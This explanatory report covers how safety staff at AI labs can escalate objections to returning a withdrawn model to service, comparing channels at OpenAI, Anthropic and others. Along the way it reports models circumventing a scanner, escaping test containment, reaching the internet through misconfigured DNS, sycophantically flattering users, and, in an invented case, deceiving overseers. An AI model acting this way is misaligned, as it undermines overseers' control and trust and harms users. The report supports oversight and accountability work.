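# Escalation routes for AI safety staff who oppose a model's return to service

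## What does it mean to oppose a model's return to service?

A model returns to service when an AI company puts it back into use after withdrawing, pausing or restricting it for dangerous behaviour. The company may restore access for customers or only for its own staff. The model may have escaped from the sealed-off computers on which the company trains and tests its models, bypassed a security check, or deceived the people who oversee it. A behavioural red line is a kind of conduct that the developer has said should stop a model's use. When a model crosses one, the company must decide whether to take it out of service and, later, whether to return it.

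People inside the company can disagree about the second decision. Safety staff test the models, build the safeguards and investigate incidents, so much of the evidence comes from them. But executives make the decision at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote theirs mainly for new and more capable models, so the rules apply only imperfectly to a returning model.

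### From withdrawal to return

In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model, able to work on its own for long stretches, that got around a scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to circumvent the scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, rebuilt the safeguards so that monitors follow the whole sequence of actions, and turned the incidents into tests.

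The obvious first evidence for returning a model to service comes from recreating the situation in which it failed and counting how often it fails again. Evaluators also need evidence about situations they did not think to recreate. Before OpenAI lets staff use a model outside research containment, it replays work records from Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how the model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's current rules.

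Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, staff put their findings into two documents. A Capabilities Report gives the results of tests of what the model can do. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains with them in place.

These rules can permit the return of a model that still misbehaves. OpenAI lists five arguments for the safety of a model that might act against its developer's wishes. Three of them are that the model has good values and has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, that people and monitoring software would catch a harmful action in time, and that the model lacks the access it would need to do harm. One argument can be enough if every plausible known path to severe harm is addressed. An evaluator who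 shows that the deception persists therefore weakens only the argument about the model's values and behavior.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The reports go first to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI staff. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. OpenAI notes in the same appendix that leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

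The board ranks above the chief executive and can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) has stated that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release over unresolved safety concerns.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, adds one more obstacle on paper. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk enough. But it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix for who decides, and there the chief executive accepts the risk. The rule therefore applies only once leadership agrees that the risk is too high. An objector may find more use in the document's requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would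 fail.

Safety staff have more power over a model that is already running. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes monitoring, expanded in August 2026, that sends likely breaches of critical security boundaries to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, which the company expects to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post on its central system for stopping research jobs, the model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Pausing a job is therefore ordinary work for these teams, but nothing in the decision chain lets them keep it paused once leadership wants to resume it.

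A returning model might not reach the SAG. The Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Those thresholds concern abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at making biological weapons. If a model was withdrawn for deception and returns with the same abilities, somebody could argue that the old report still covers it. An objector could reply that the SAG itself settles ambiguous cases, and that OpenAI undertakes to review its safeguards on reasonable evidence that they are not working. She could also point out that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and from there to the public, as 日本時事新聞 reports, though the SAG only sometimes examines the decision at each stage. These rules may change further. *OpenAI is rewriting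 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the Preparedness Framework.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. This is worth doing because an evaluator has a stronger case to take elsewhere if the SAG shared their view and leadership overruled them anyway than if they failed to convince the SAG. Knowing the rules well enough to invoke them is also difficult. In Obsolete's April 2025 news story *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former employee recalled of the company's safety procedures, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

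### Who decides at Anthropic

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the executive who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under version 2 of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and the RSO together made the final decision on whether a model could go ahead. Before proceeding, they shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Ordinary safety staff could comment but had no vote. As one of the two decision-makers, the RSO came closer to having a veto than any safety official does in OpenAI's chain.

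When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it described the new documents but did not mention who signs them. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how its models' capabilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards fit together. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, but as of February no current model required such a review. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it does not treat them as "hard commitments".

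This affects what an objector can claim, because a noncompliance report must identify a rule in the company's own safety framework that the company has broken. Earlier versions of the RSP were built on if-then rules that required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards if a model passed a given capability level. Missing a goal under version 3.0 is not a breach in the same sense, so an evaluator will more often be disputing a judgement that the framework allows. The old rules would not have settled every dispute either, because Anthropic found its pre-set capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models were near a threshold, and no test could show whether they had passed it.

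### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

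OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault partly to a new training signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model before launch, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concern against the favourable results, launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

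OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had some for deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to change this and to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look fine and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. This is about as close as the company has come in public to a behavioural red line for a model that deceives its overseers. However, OpenAI still decides whether to block a launch, and the testers gained no veto.

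The evidence does not justify calling this an overruled objection. None of the testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI did not disclose how many had doubts, whether any of them asked for a delay, or who made the decision. The company also did not face a decision about return, because it restored the older version. The case does show that a hunch has little influence when the metrics are good, and that OpenAI reversed itself only after the public had used the model.

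### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses of 2026 came closer to the question of return. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced the first on 18 August and gave two reasons. In July, the company's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for cyberattack ability in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by graded trial and error) on its latest model for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. Many other jobs would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

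The second pause followed a small incident on 20 September. An agent, a model working by itself, was doing a training task that involved search when it found a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers.

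On 28 September, with the pause still on, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". By 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had its strongest models attacking the new containment, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes frontier training running offline, with monitors on all of the models' activity and an automatic stop if a model reaches the internet. OpenAI published the last two posts after the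 restart, so an outsider cannot easily tell which measures were conditions for it and which came later.

Also on 28 September, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns that its researchers had voiced, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Leadership agreed with the researchers in this case, so it doesn't show what happens when leadership disagrees. Much less is public about the 1 October restart, and we don't know what the SAG recommended or whether anybody argued for a longer pause. Staff do have one way to make such information public. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident,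 and when people disagree, the SAG decides.

### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. A company withdraws a model for deceiving its overseers, a behavior it had named as a red line, and retrains it. An evaluator on the company's safety staff then runs 200 tests that recreate the conditions of the old failures, and the model deceives in 3 of them. She objects in writing to its return. An executive with authority over the decision reads her objection and returns the model to service.

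Both may be reasonable. Three in 200 is 1.5%, and with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 4.3%. The executive can point out that the tests were designed to provoke deception, that ordinary work rarely will, and that the model is now monitored. The evaluator can answer that at the measured rate, 10,000 comparable tasks would produce about 150 deceptions. She may also suspect that retraining has partly taught the model to recognise tests. The company defined its red line as a kind of conduct and set no rate at which a retrained model could return to service. She could file a noncompliance report if the framework required a set of tests with no deceptions, but because it doesn't, she may have only a disagreement.

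Her position raises three separate questions: whether she may object, whether she is protected if she does, and whether she can stop the model's return. At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or about how the company applies it. Her protection depends on what the company can do to her afterwards, and on whether the law would treat a dismissal or demotion as retaliation, meaning punishment for a protected report. That varies with her job, what she reported and whom she told. Under either company's chain, she can stop the return only by persuading someone who has the authority to do so, even if the company invites her objection and leaves her career untouched.

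These are the routes open to her:

- She can put her objection into the review itself, so that the executive has to decide with it on the table.
- She can use the company's internal reporting channel, and file a noncompliance report if she can identify a rule that the return broke.
- She can try to reach the board or its safety committee.
- She can report to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, with SB 53's protection if her job and her report fit its definitions.
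- She can look for another whistleblower law that covers the facts, such as the law on misleading investors, and go to the agency that enforces it.
- She can speak to journalists or outside researchers, at the risk that the company dismisses her for breach of confidence.
- She can resign and say why, unless she has signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company.

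## How do reporting channels inside the labs work?

An evaluator who loses the argument during the review can still file a report through her company's internal channel. The company's response depends on whether she alleges noncompliance or only disagrees with the executives' judgement. Anthropic designed its published channel for reports of noncompliance. OpenAI accepts both kinds of complaint but formally investigates only misconduct.

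### Anthropic's noncompliance channel

Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Other wrongdoing, including breaches of the law, came under separate policies that Anthropic had not published, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns. Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members, though AIWI reads it as also open to research partners and the outside organisations that test models.

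Staff can give their names or report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, assessed a version of the policy dated 24 March 2026 and gave it full marks for letting investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages. But anonymity would do little to protect the evaluator in the invented example. She ran the tests herself and has already objected in writing, so anyone who read a report about 3 deceptions in 200 tests would guess that she had sent it.

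Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sends reports by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who was Jared Kaplan when the policy came out. Complaints about the RSO's own conduct used to go to the company's president. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, promises staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO and, if the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one board member. The president, Daniela Amodei, could meet both conditions because she is also a director. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, makes the final decision on deployment together with the RSO. An evaluator who believes the two of them broke the policy would want to know which director will read her report. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic zero out of ten for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

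Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any problems it confirms, and document both the report and the findings, but it gives no deadline. The Future of Life Institute scored it zero on each of three measures: acknowledging a report within seven days, giving feedback within three months, and letting the reporter appeal. The institute also gives a zero when it finds no information, so Anthropic may do some of these things without having said so.

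Anthropic's board hears about every report in quarterly updates, whether or not the investigation confirms it. The company notifies the directors promptly only if it has substantiated the report and the breach involves a material safety risk, and it may then tell the public as well. So if the Responsible Scaling Officer looks into a complaint about a returned model and finds nothing wrong, the directors might not learn of it until the model has been back in service for three months.

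Anthropic forbids retaliation against people who report. The Future of Life Institute gave it full marks for listing the punishments it prohibits and for protecting reporters who make honest mistakes. In the company survey behind the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said it had also set penalties for retaliation and a procedure for investigating claims of it. Anthropic scored zero on protecting employees who go to the press after the internal channel has failed, because its policy does not clearly cover them. Anthropic also describes internal reports of noncompliance as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law the company meant and said it would ask.

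### What version 3 leaves to report

Version 3 of the RSP gives an evaluator fewer rules to cite about how safe a model must be. For models that might act against people's wishes, Anthropic commits to describing their tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following that standard alone. The stricter standard asks a developer to make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Even under that standard, evidence that a model does not tend to deceive is only one of several things the argument might include. If Anthropic returned a model to service after it had deceived in 3 of 200 tests, that result alone would not mean Anthropic had broken a rule.

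The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, receives noncompliance reports and interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a staff member claims that a model's return to service breached the policy, the officer can answer that she has misread it.

Version 3 did add documents and approvals, though, and the company can fail to produce or obtain them. Under the July text, she could report any of the following:

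- A Risk Report leaves out her test results. Anthropic must document the evaluations of each model the report covers, with their results.
- The chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report but keep staff criticism of it from the board or from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- Leadership justifies going ahead largely on the ground that competitors' models make the added risk small, and does so without the explicit approval of the board and the Trust.
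- The company abandons a safeguard that it described in a Risk Report and does not track and report the change.
- It skips the outside review that it owes when a model could automate AI research and the public report omits information needed to judge the risk.

An evaluator has a much stronger complaint if she believes leadership hid her results than if she believes it misjudged them, and she can check a document to see whether they were hidden. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures. The review does not cover whether its decisions were right.

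The timing of reports can still work against her, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis only if a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed or, for a model in internal use, poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A retrained model with the same abilities as before might meet neither condition. The company could return it to customers the day after publishing a report, and she would have to wait months to see whether the next one described her tests honestly.

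Version 3 also changed Anthropic's commitments on pausing. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current one still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are as good. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it may also pause in other circumstances, but it is not required to.

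Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. It also said in February that a single company might be unable to put some of the old policy's safeguards in place. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were not persuaded. They saw a "moving goalpost" across the industry, and the institute's first recommendation for Anthropic is to reverse the change.

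Either way, employees have lost one kind of violation they could report. They could once allege that a model lacked its required safeguards, a claim about the model and the company's own security. To allege a breach of the new duty to delay, they would first have to show what leadership believed about its competitors, and few safety staff would have evidence of that.

She cannot easily report the loosening itself either. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If they follow that procedure and publish the new text by the day it takes effect, they have complied with the policy, even if they removed the rule she was relying on. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Most of these changes were small, and one gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review. But the July revision guarantees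 a fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 people rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Other staff with that clearance see a lightly redacted version, so fewer people can notice an omission. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of the material as reasons for the change.

An employee with a plain disagreement can raise it elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the noncompliance channel, the only one it describes as anonymous. Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing policy covered pressure to compromise safety standards and credible safety concerns that break no specific rule. The company may well have promised, then, to protect an employee who reports a disagreement, but how it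 handles such a report is much less clear.

### OpenAI's Integrity Line

OpenAI accepts a broader range of reports but promises less about some of them. In April 2024 it opened its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour (OpenAI, 2026). Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on 12 January, separates misconduct reports from AI safety concerns and sets out a different procedure for each.

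At OpenAI, misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. The company then decides whether anyone committed a violation. The person who made the report hears back within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances. If the allegation is serious, the company may also inform the board's Audit Committee.

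OpenAI's policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm people. Its examples include unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards and gaps in the launch process, so an evaluator's objection to a model's return to service would qualify. The Compliance team, which runs the Integrity Line, discusses the concern with experts. It may then take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it may conclude that the company has already made a "business or policy decision" with the right people involved. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

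The review is meant to establish whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. In the invented example, an executive with the authority to decide read the evaluator's objection and returned the model to service anyway. Compliance could confirm that the executive had that authority and had read the objection, then close the matter without asking whether the decision was right. The evaluator would have a better case if her results had never reached the executive, or if the Safeguards Report had described the old failures as fixed.

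OpenAI asks staff who have lost an argument to consider whether the decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable, because people who know a model well will often disagree about it, and a company that investigated every lost argument would struggle to decide anything. But OpenAI's own staff judge whether the debate was meaningful, and the employee cannot appeal if they judge badly.

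How she describes a broken rule can also affect how OpenAI handles her report. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework among its AI safety concerns, which get the informal review, but it lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which gets an investigator. If an executive skipped a required test and she has a message showing the executive knew it was required, she should report it as misconduct and attach the message.

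OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. Its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a poor review a month after someone objects could lead to a dispute over whether it was retaliation. Under the same policy, leaking to the media and using other communication channels without authorisation are misconduct, so an employee who takes her concern outside could be reported herself. OpenAI protects disclosures to government agencies but otherwise holds current and former staff to their confidentiality agreements.

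AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compared OpenAI's revised policy with the three-page 2024 version. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company. It particularly welcomed the deadlines, but OpenAI sets those out in its provisions on misconduct. For a safety concern raised anonymously, the company promises only to say when its review has ended, and by then the model could have been back in service for weeks.

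AIWI also found no way for an employee to appeal or to go straight to the Safety and Security Committee. It could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and the executives. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly progress updates the law requires. OpenAI may send them anyway. AIWI credited the company with opening the channel to all staff, not only those the law covers.

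### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published much less about their channels. Outsiders know about these channels mainly from codes of conduct and from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute, which the table uses for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Company | Scope | Anonymity | Recipient | Route past management | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
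| Anthropic | Breaches of the RSP | Yes, with two-way messages | RSO or another executive | A board member, if the report concerns the RSO | No |
| OpenAI | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Yes, with two-way messages | Compliance; for misconduct also managers, HR or Legal | Only if Compliance refers the matter to a board committee | No |
| Google DeepMind | Breaches of law or the safety framework, and wider safety concerns | Yes, with technical protection | Several channels under Google's code of conduct | A separate channel for complaints about executives, according to the institute's scores | No |
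| Meta | Its code of conduct; rules for AI risks still in development | Yes, under the planned AI rules | Under those rules, a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | None that the institute credited | No |
| xAI | Breaches of law | Yes, but no stated technical protection | Managers, HR or Legal | A government authority | No |

Meta's planned rules would let staff report breaches of its safety framework and dangers to the public from catastrophic risks. Every report would end up with the executives responsible for AI, which could alert them to a problem they didn't know about but wouldn't help if they had caused it. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written policies reasonable but said the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy covered violations of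 law and set no deadlines for handling a report. An xAI employee who opposed a lawful decision to return a model to service would therefore have no listed ground for a report.

The institute's scores are a weak basis for comparing the top-scoring companies. It rated 29 features of each company's arrangements from zero to ten, and the averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. Google came second without publishing a dedicated policy because the institute counted the company's own survey answers. AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies that ranked Google in the bottom three.

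Some individual scores also look wrong. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, though the Integrity Line provides it, according to the company's policy. It received full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI could not find this channel in the policy. OpenAI told the institute in 2025 that staff could report to a board member or committee, which may explain the score, but no director or committee that an employee can write to is named in the January policy. For anyone thinking of using one of these channels, the company's policy is a better guide than its average score.

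### Do staff trust these channels?

The main criticism of these channels is that the people who run them answer to the decision-makers. At Anthropic, the RSO helps make the decision and then receives complaints about it. Employees can instead choose an executive who does not report to the RSO, but that executive may well report to the chief executive, who also made the decision. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised a similar objection to OpenAI's earlier arrangement, in which reports went through the legal team that would defend the company in a dispute. OpenAI has since put Compliance in charge, which removes the most obvious conflict, but Compliance is still part of a company whose chief executive may have approved the model's return.

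Before Anthropic published its reporting policy, one employee defended the channel in an online discussion. The employee called it a real option that Anthropic expects people to consider, and argued that upholding the policy mattered more than publishing it. They said they would normally raise a worry openly in a work chat first, and were confident that colleagues would welcome it. This is some evidence about the company's culture, but the employee was imagining how a report would go rather than describing one they had made, and had no quarrel with leadership at the time.

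AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors from several AI companies. Its *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know about their employer's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working life harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another said that managers received an automatic notice when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no numbers, and people willing to talk to a whistleblowers' organisation are probably more distrustful than their colleagues. Still, such notices could deter people from using even a well-designed hotline.

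Figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, suggest that caution is reasonable. About three quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their company. AIWI reports that people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. Most people start inside the company, so most victims of retaliation would have done so even if the choice made no difference. A company also cannot punish someone whose report it never sees. The 95% figure therefore does not mean that reporting internally makes retaliation almost certain, but it does show that an internal report gives no immunity. AIWI advises employees with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before they escalate it. It warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable,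 particularly where the employment contract allows dismissal at will.

The companies could reduce some of this distrust by publishing figures on their reporting channels. None of them regularly publishes how many reports it receives, how many it substantiates or what happens to the people who made them, and the Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. Anthropic has come closest. According to AIWI, it once informally shared information about use of its channel during a review of the RSP with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and it has promised to monitor how well it follows the noncompliance policy, though it has not promised to publish the results. Companies can publish such figures without exposing anyone or revealing trade secrets. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54% published statistics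 on their whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. An AI company could also publish how many times an internal report led it to delay a model or take one out of service.

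## Can staff take an objection to the board?

Once the chief executive has approved a model's return to service, only the directors can still stop it from inside the company. They can order him to wait and dismiss him if he refuses. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a policy giving staff a general right to write to directors about a decision they think is wrong. The evaluator in the invented example would have to hope that somebody passed her objection on, or send it herself and accept the risk.

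### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Obsolete reported that its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees. By September, Altman had left the committee and OpenAI had made it an independent oversight committee. OpenAI named four members: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

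In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. If the evaluator's report of 3 deceptions in 200 tests reached the committee, at least two of its members could judge the tests for themselves.

OpenAI put the committee's powers into formal agreements in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and agreed not to object to it in return for a set of undertakings. Those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) include the following:

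- The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where the company's risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.
- The chair of the SSC cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive.
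- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- Within a year, at least one director besides the chair must serve on the nonprofit's board alone.

For an objector, the SSC's most useful power is to halt a release that the thresholds permit. The SSC could stop a returned model simply because it agreed with the evaluator, even if the model broke no rule and Compliance had closed the complaint.

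The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. They also make that authority harder to remove, because OpenAI must notify California's Attorney General before it materially changes the SSC's powers, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. But the memorandum binds only OpenAI and the Attorney General, so it gives employees no rights.

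It is less clear whether the committee's powers cover every return to service. Returning a model to customers looks like a release, but returning it only to the company's own staff may not count as one. The committee does also oversee "model development and deployment" more broadly. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security.

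Until 2026, outsiders could not tell whether the SSC had ever used its power. Kolter declined to say in 2025, citing confidentiality. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback.

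That testimony answers part of Weissman's criticism. But Kolter's account does not specify which models the committee delayed, why it delayed them, or whether an employee's objection played any part.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company. At the time of its assessment, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. Christiano's appointment after the assessment improved matters a little, because he serves on the nonprofit's board and only observes the company's. The nonprofit can also require the company to provide staff at no charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision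 on how many it reasonably needs.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors balance the public interest against profit but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this. The Trust has five seats for trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, none of whom may have a financial stake in the company. When a trustee leaves, the others choose a successor in consultation with Anthropic.

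The trustees' main power is to elect directors. They hold a special class of shares that at first let them choose one of five directors, and would later let them choose two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, which Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates to 14 April 2026. On that board of seven, the Trust's four appointees (Narasimhan, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) could outvote Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi if all four agreed.

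The Trust cannot itself keep a model out of service, but it can advise Anthropic's leadership, demand an outside review under the current RSP, and replace directors it thinks have neglected safety. The directors matter more to an objector than the Trust does, because they can give the chief executive an order right away.

People disagree about how much of a check this is. Supporters can point out that the trustees gain nothing from a release and have now chosen a majority of the directors. Critics say that a large enough majority of stockholders can apparently change or abolish the Trust without the trustees' agreement, and they complained for years that Anthropic had not published the details. If the critics are right, the Trust is safest when it avoids doing anything the big investors would oppose.

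Directors whom the Trust elects also owe duties to stockholders, as Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, pointed out in 2024. He was confident that what happened at OpenAI in November 2023 could not happen at Anthropic. His confidence may reassure investors, but it should worry an employee who is counting on the board to overrule the chief executive. The duty is probably less of an obstacle to delaying one model than to removing the chief executive. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to give up some revenue for safety if they weigh both properly.

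Since April 2026 the Trust has had enough votes to check management, but there is no public record of it using them to do so. The evaluator would also have to argue her case differently at the two companies, because OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the money a delay would cost, while Anthropic's are. At Anthropic, it would help to explain why the risk outweighs that cost.

### Can an employee write to a director?

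Under OpenAI's published policy, Compliance decides whether to refer a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's memorandum with California has no clause that lets staff contact the committee directly.

Anthropic promises staff a route to a director only for reports of noncompliance that concern the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct. It doesn't promise that route to an employee who only disagrees with the decision to return a model to service, though their complaint might still reach the directors in the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires.

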